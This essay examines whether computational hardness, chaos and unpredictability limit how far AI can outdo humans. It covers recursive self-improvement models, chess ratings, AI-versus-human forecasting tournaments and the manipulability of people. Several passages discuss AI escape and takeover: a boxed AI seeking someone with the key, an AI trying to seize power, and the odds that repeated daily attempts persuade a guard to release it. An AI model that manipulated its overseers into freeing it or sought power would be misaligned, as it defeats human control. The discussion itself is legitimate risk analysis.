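Even if neither people nor machines can solve NP-hard problems quickly or forecast chaos for long, one may still do much better than the other. Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's argument that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as well as computers, so it implies nothing about the difference between them. Aaronson adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave us, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

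### Naam's argument about machines that design machines

Some people expect an AI that can do AI research to design a smarter AI, which will design a smarter one still, until people lose control of events. In two blog posts in early 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam argued that this process would soon fizzle out, because each increase in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last. His example from chemistry was simulating molecules, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the number of steps grows with the square of the problem's size.

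Naam calculated that if designing intelligence gets harder at the same rate, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. With twice the team's ability, it could reach √2, or about 1.41, times the team's intelligence, which is about 70% of its own. But the calculation wrongly assumes that the team can build only an AI as intelligent as itself, when the team has just built one twice as intelligent.

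Naam's second post used a better model by a reader, Paul Baumbart. In this model, a designer of intelligence 1 can create a machine of intelligence 2. If research ability is proportional to intelligence, and D(x) is the difficulty of creating a machine of intelligence x, then a designer of intelligence a can create a machine for which

D(x) = a × D(2).

The table applies this rule repeatedly, starting with a team of intelligence 1.

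| Difficulty of creating intelligence x | First five machines | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | None |
| x^2 | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 | 4 |
| x^3 | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79, 2.82 | 2.83 |
| e^x | 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10, 3.13 | 3.15 |

Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence prevents a runaway. Branwen replies that intelligence can be dangerous without growing forever, because people can lose control of it well before it reaches a physical limit. In the x^2 row, the machines end up four times as good at AI research as the whole team that built the first one.

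The model also gives every machine the same amount of computing power. If each machine instead ran on twice as many computers as its designer, and this doubled its research ability, the machines in the x^2 row would have intelligences of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as if there were no diminishing returns. Those in the e^x row would also keep improving, but by only about one unit per generation.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a later version of the question, in which the hardware stays fixed and better software lets the same computers do more research. Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last if the returns to that research are above a certain threshold, and more time if they are below it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also considers a middle case, in which AI research speeds up by some multiple but doesn't explode. We can't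 tell from complexity theory which case is real, because nobody has shown how the difficulty of designing better AI grows. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compares the problem to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several numbers that nobody knows.

In Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, Naam is certain that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, but thinks they are much harder to build and further away than enthusiasts believe.

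### Branwen's reply, step by step

Branwen disputes each step of the wider argument: that most important tasks are computationally hard, that the best reasoner can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that solving them brings only slightly larger rewards.

The claim about tasks fails partly because many real instances are easy, and partly because a reasoner can often change the task. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor. The US National Security Agency has often read secret messages without solving the mathematical problems that protect them. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, its methods included tapping fibre-optic cables and tampering with computers in the mail. An AI in one of Adams's boxes might likewise look for someone who has the key.

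The sceptics overlook how much reasoners differ in speed and resources. Better code or specialised chips can make one program thousands of times faster than another, even when their running times grow at the same rate. As the sceptics say, the faster program can solve only slightly larger problems if running time grows exponentially with problem size, but it can solve much larger ones if the growth is only polynomial.

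Branwen's best objection is to the claim about rewards, since a small advantage can bring a large reward. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a major advantage by cutting its costs by 1% or 2%. But these examples are mostly contests in which the winner takes a large share, whereas a farmer who grows 2% more wheat usually has about 2% more to sell.

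Branwen also compares animals by neuron count. A house mouse has about 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Each extra neuron seems to add less than the one before, since a cat isn't ten times better than a mouse at most things. Yet humans have remade the planet and driven many other species extinct.

It isn't clear how much of this success came from individual intelligence. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that people built modern civilisation with roughly the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. Newton wasn't necessarily smarter than Archimedes, but he had nearly two thousand more years of other people's work to build on. This weakens the comparison with animals, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless, because AI systems can also build on one another's work, and copying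 a trained system takes far less time than educating a person.

### Chess and Go

Games are the clearest test of whether computational hardness keeps reasoners close in ability. Playing perfect chess on an *n*-by-*n* board provably takes exponential time, and in 1983 John Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules. Most theorists therefore think these problems are harder than any in NP. People and machines both fall far short of perfect play, but machines now beat the best people easily.

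In an essay that Branwen quotes, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear for their jobs, because some problems will always be too hard for computers. He then cited chess and Go as games that computers already played better than any human. His argument now looks weak for mathematicians too, since AI systems proved many of their open conjectures in the autumn of 2026.

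The Elo rating system shows how large the gap in chess is. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The difference is 476 points, which gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. If Komodo won 94% of games and lost the rest, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time. Strong players draw often, so a more realistic split might be 88% wins and 12% draws. Komodo would then fail to win the match only if all five games were drawn, which has a chance of about 1 in 40,000.

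A much smaller advantage also becomes decisive if the contest lasts long enough. A player who wins 55% of games wins a best-of-five match only 59% of the time, but a best-of-1,001 match 99.9% of the time.

Chess also suggests that extra computing power can bring a large advantage despite exponential growth. A thousandfold faster machine can look only a few moves further ahead, but that is enough to catch mistakes that the slower machine misses. By an old rule of thumb among chess programmers, each doubling of speed adds at least 50 rating points, though the gain shrinks at the highest levels. A thousandfold speedup is about ten doublings, or 500 points, which gives the faster machine an expected score of about 0.95 against the slower one.

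All this assumes that the contest has fixed rules and that neither side is missing information. A small advantage also adds up only if the contest lasts long enough and early bad luck doesn't end it. An AI that tries to seize power and fails, for example, may not get many more attempts.

### Does extra skill pay less over longer horizons?

Barak and Edelman make a stronger argument for the sceptics, based on noise rather than NP-hardness. They accept that AI will surpass people at many tasks, including programming and hacking. But the further ahead a plan reaches, the more its outcome depends on accidents and other people's decisions. Eventually even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule, such as expecting little to change. They therefore expect AI to have a much bigger advantage over human engineers than over human chief executives.

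Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI with long-term goals would have to outdo people who have AI tools of their own, whereas the usual comparison is with unaided people. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another made up entirely of AIs. The human would ask the advisers for proposals with results that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive might choose a strategy that it couldn't explain, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of a huge tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would be worth much in a world this unpredictable.

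According to the formula for the prediction horizon, a forecaster who measures a chaotic system a thousand times more precisely than a rival can predict it for only 6.9 Lyapunov times longer. Both do well on short forecasts and fail on very long ones, so the better forecaster has a large advantage only in between. The value of that advantage depends on what people can do with the extra time. Someone who could predict cold spells 13 days ahead, when everyone else could predict them only seven days ahead, might make a fortune trading natural gas.

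Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. They cite average scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests, where 5 is average and the standard deviation is about 2. Doctors scored 7.4 and economists 7.0, but members of parliament scored 6.4 and mayors 6.2. They infer that jobs with longer horizons need less cognitive skill. But in the same data, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 and those of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 5.8, though the bigger companies presumably don't have shorter horizons.

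Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, gives another explanation for the Swedish figures. If leaders also need charisma, and few people have both great charisma and very high test scores, companies and voters will often choose the charismatic candidate. Heninger thinks chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but doesn't bring it close to zero, and doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

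Chess gives some support to that doubt. Teams of a person and a program regularly beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But Barak and Edelman note that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. Running a company is much less like a calculation than chess is, so people may stay useful there for longer.

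The limit on how far ahead a reasoner can predict also matters less when it can correct its plan along the way, and a faster reasoner can correct its plan more often.

### How well do machines forecast world events?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the sceptics' argument testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think machines beat people at chess mainly because chess rewards fast calculation, which matters in few other areas. In many other areas, they argue, people are already close to the limit and the remaining error comes from chance.

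The forecasting website Metaculus has tested something close to this since 2024. It compares ten professional forecasters, selected for their records on the site, with the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, then combines each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it. The bots get the last 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' answers.

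If the professionals give probability p to what happens and the bots give it q, the professionals lead by 100 × ln(p/q) points on that question. For example, they lead by 20 points if they give it 55% and the bots give it 45%. The table uses figures from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Professionals' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
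| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

A lead of 0.26 points is like assigning the right answer a probability of 50.13% instead of 50%, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from luck. Until mid-2025 the gap was, if anything, widening, so anyone who extended that trend would have been badly wrong about 2026.

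In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Teamwork helps bots only up to a point. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that two people finished ahead of the best AI in the spring of 2026. In September AI systems took the top two places, and *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that no AI had won before. Luck plays a large part in who wins a single contest, so the team comparison is better evidence. Forecaster de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that by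 August 2026 he had changed his mind, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

A separate test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with them. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on estimating how they would have done on later questions.

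Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in either season of 2026. Its objection that tournament questions are all short-term is harder to answer. A typical question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Barak and Edelman's claim is about plans that take years, so a tournament that tested it would need years to score.

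### A ceiling or a crossing point?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots have caught up with the professionals because both are close to the best possible forecast, and they will stay roughly level. But the bots may instead be overtaking the professionals. People and machines also looked evenly matched at chess when IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and machines then pulled ahead.

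With only two seasons of data, the improvement from 1.25 to 0.26 points could easily be chance. In the spring the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way on 99 questions, so even if the bots had really been two points better, Metaculus probably couldn't have shown it. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions.

A quicker test is to average the two teams' forecasts. If both teams are near the limit, the average should barely improve on either. If it clearly beats both, each team knows something the other doesn't, and human performance is below the limit.

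Scores on ForecastBench are harder to interpret because many questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, models may match people only because both stay close to the same market price. That price could be near the limit of what anyone can predict, or a shared source of error.

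Even a small lead could matter because a forecaster can use it repeatedly. Suppose a bot bets at odds set by the professionals' probabilities and divides all its money among the possible outcomes according to its own probabilities. After each question, its money is multiplied by q/p, the ratio in Metaculus's score. With an average lead of one point, its money grows by about 1% per bet. After 1,000 such bets in a row, the bot would have about 22,000 times its starting money.

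In practice, people would stop accepting the bets long before then. Still, this is how an advantage too small for Metaculus to detect could become a large one. A founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. At a compounded gain of 1% per bet, that would take about 1,100 bets. Alexander believes the story, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to tell people about it.

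A reasoner can also have a large advantage over an equally accurate one if its forecasts are cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI can answer far more questions in that time, so a planner who uses it can check many options that nobody would pay people to study.

But a planner needs *conditional* forecasts, such as how a strike would affect an election. Alexander counts this as an open challenge for AI forecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because we never see the results of options nobody chose. The tournament results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well AI would plan.

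### Why the Fragile Families Challenge went badly

Predicting what will happen to one person may be harder than predicting an election. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well people's outcomes could be predicted. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. From this data, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

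The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11% smaller than when guessing the average. The most complicated machine-learning methods did little better than a simple formula with four variables.

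How strongly this suggests a low ceiling depends on what the teams lacked. In 2024 Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues published a follow-up study, based on interviews with 40 of the families, that divided the prediction error into two parts. *Learning error* arises when an algorithm has too few examples to find the right pattern, which is likely with thousands of variables and only about 2,000 families to learn from. *Irreducible error* would remain even with unlimited examples of the same kind. It comes from things the surveys measured badly or never asked about, and from events after the child was nine.

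"Irreducible" in this sense means only that nobody can remove the error using those particular variables. A new survey question might reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same term for error caused by chance itself. Calling the error irreducible in their sense is a much stronger claim, and the Challenge doesn't support it.

The Challenge also does not show that human lives are chaotic. If chaos were the main obstacle, measuring the same things a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only a fixed amount, whereas one new fact can make a large difference when the main obstacle is missing data. Knowing that a family has just missed two months' rent would probably help predict eviction more than any amount of extra detail about the child's first nine years.

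A limit caused by missing data binds some predictors less than others. A bank or a phone company has data about people that no survey recorded, and an AI that reads someone's messages every day could have even more. People's lives would still be partly unpredictable, because accidents and other people's choices also shape them.

### Are unpredictable people harder to manipulate?

Heninger argues in AI Impacts that chaos in the brain makes people less "hackable". If nobody can predict exactly how someone will respond to a particular text or image, nobody can design one that reliably makes that person do something strange. The best available models of people may be rules of thumb, which we get partly by imagining ourselves in someone else's place. A superintelligence might have better rules than ours, but Heninger suspects there is a fairly low limit on how well any such rules can work. He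 suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed.

People's reactions can be predictable even when their neurons behave chaotically. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone every time, although no two brains fire in exactly the same way.

A manipulator may also not care who responds. If a fraudulent message works on one person in 1,000, sending it to a million people will produce about 1,000 victims, and the fraudster doesn't need to predict who they will be. Insurance companies rely on averages in the same way.

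Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt superhuman persuasion, but because people resist acting against their own interests. They point out that tests of AI persuasion often ask people only to change an opinion or donate a £20 bonus to charity. Barak and Edelman similarly observe that being much smarter than a dog doesn't make it easy to talk the dog out of a bone. These are fair criticisms of the evidence, but they concern motives rather than chaos.

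Heninger's argument works best when a manipulator needs one particular person to do one particular thing and has only one chance. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance each day of persuading a guard to let it out, regardless of what happened on earlier days. It will probably fail on any given day, but over a year of daily conversations, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%.
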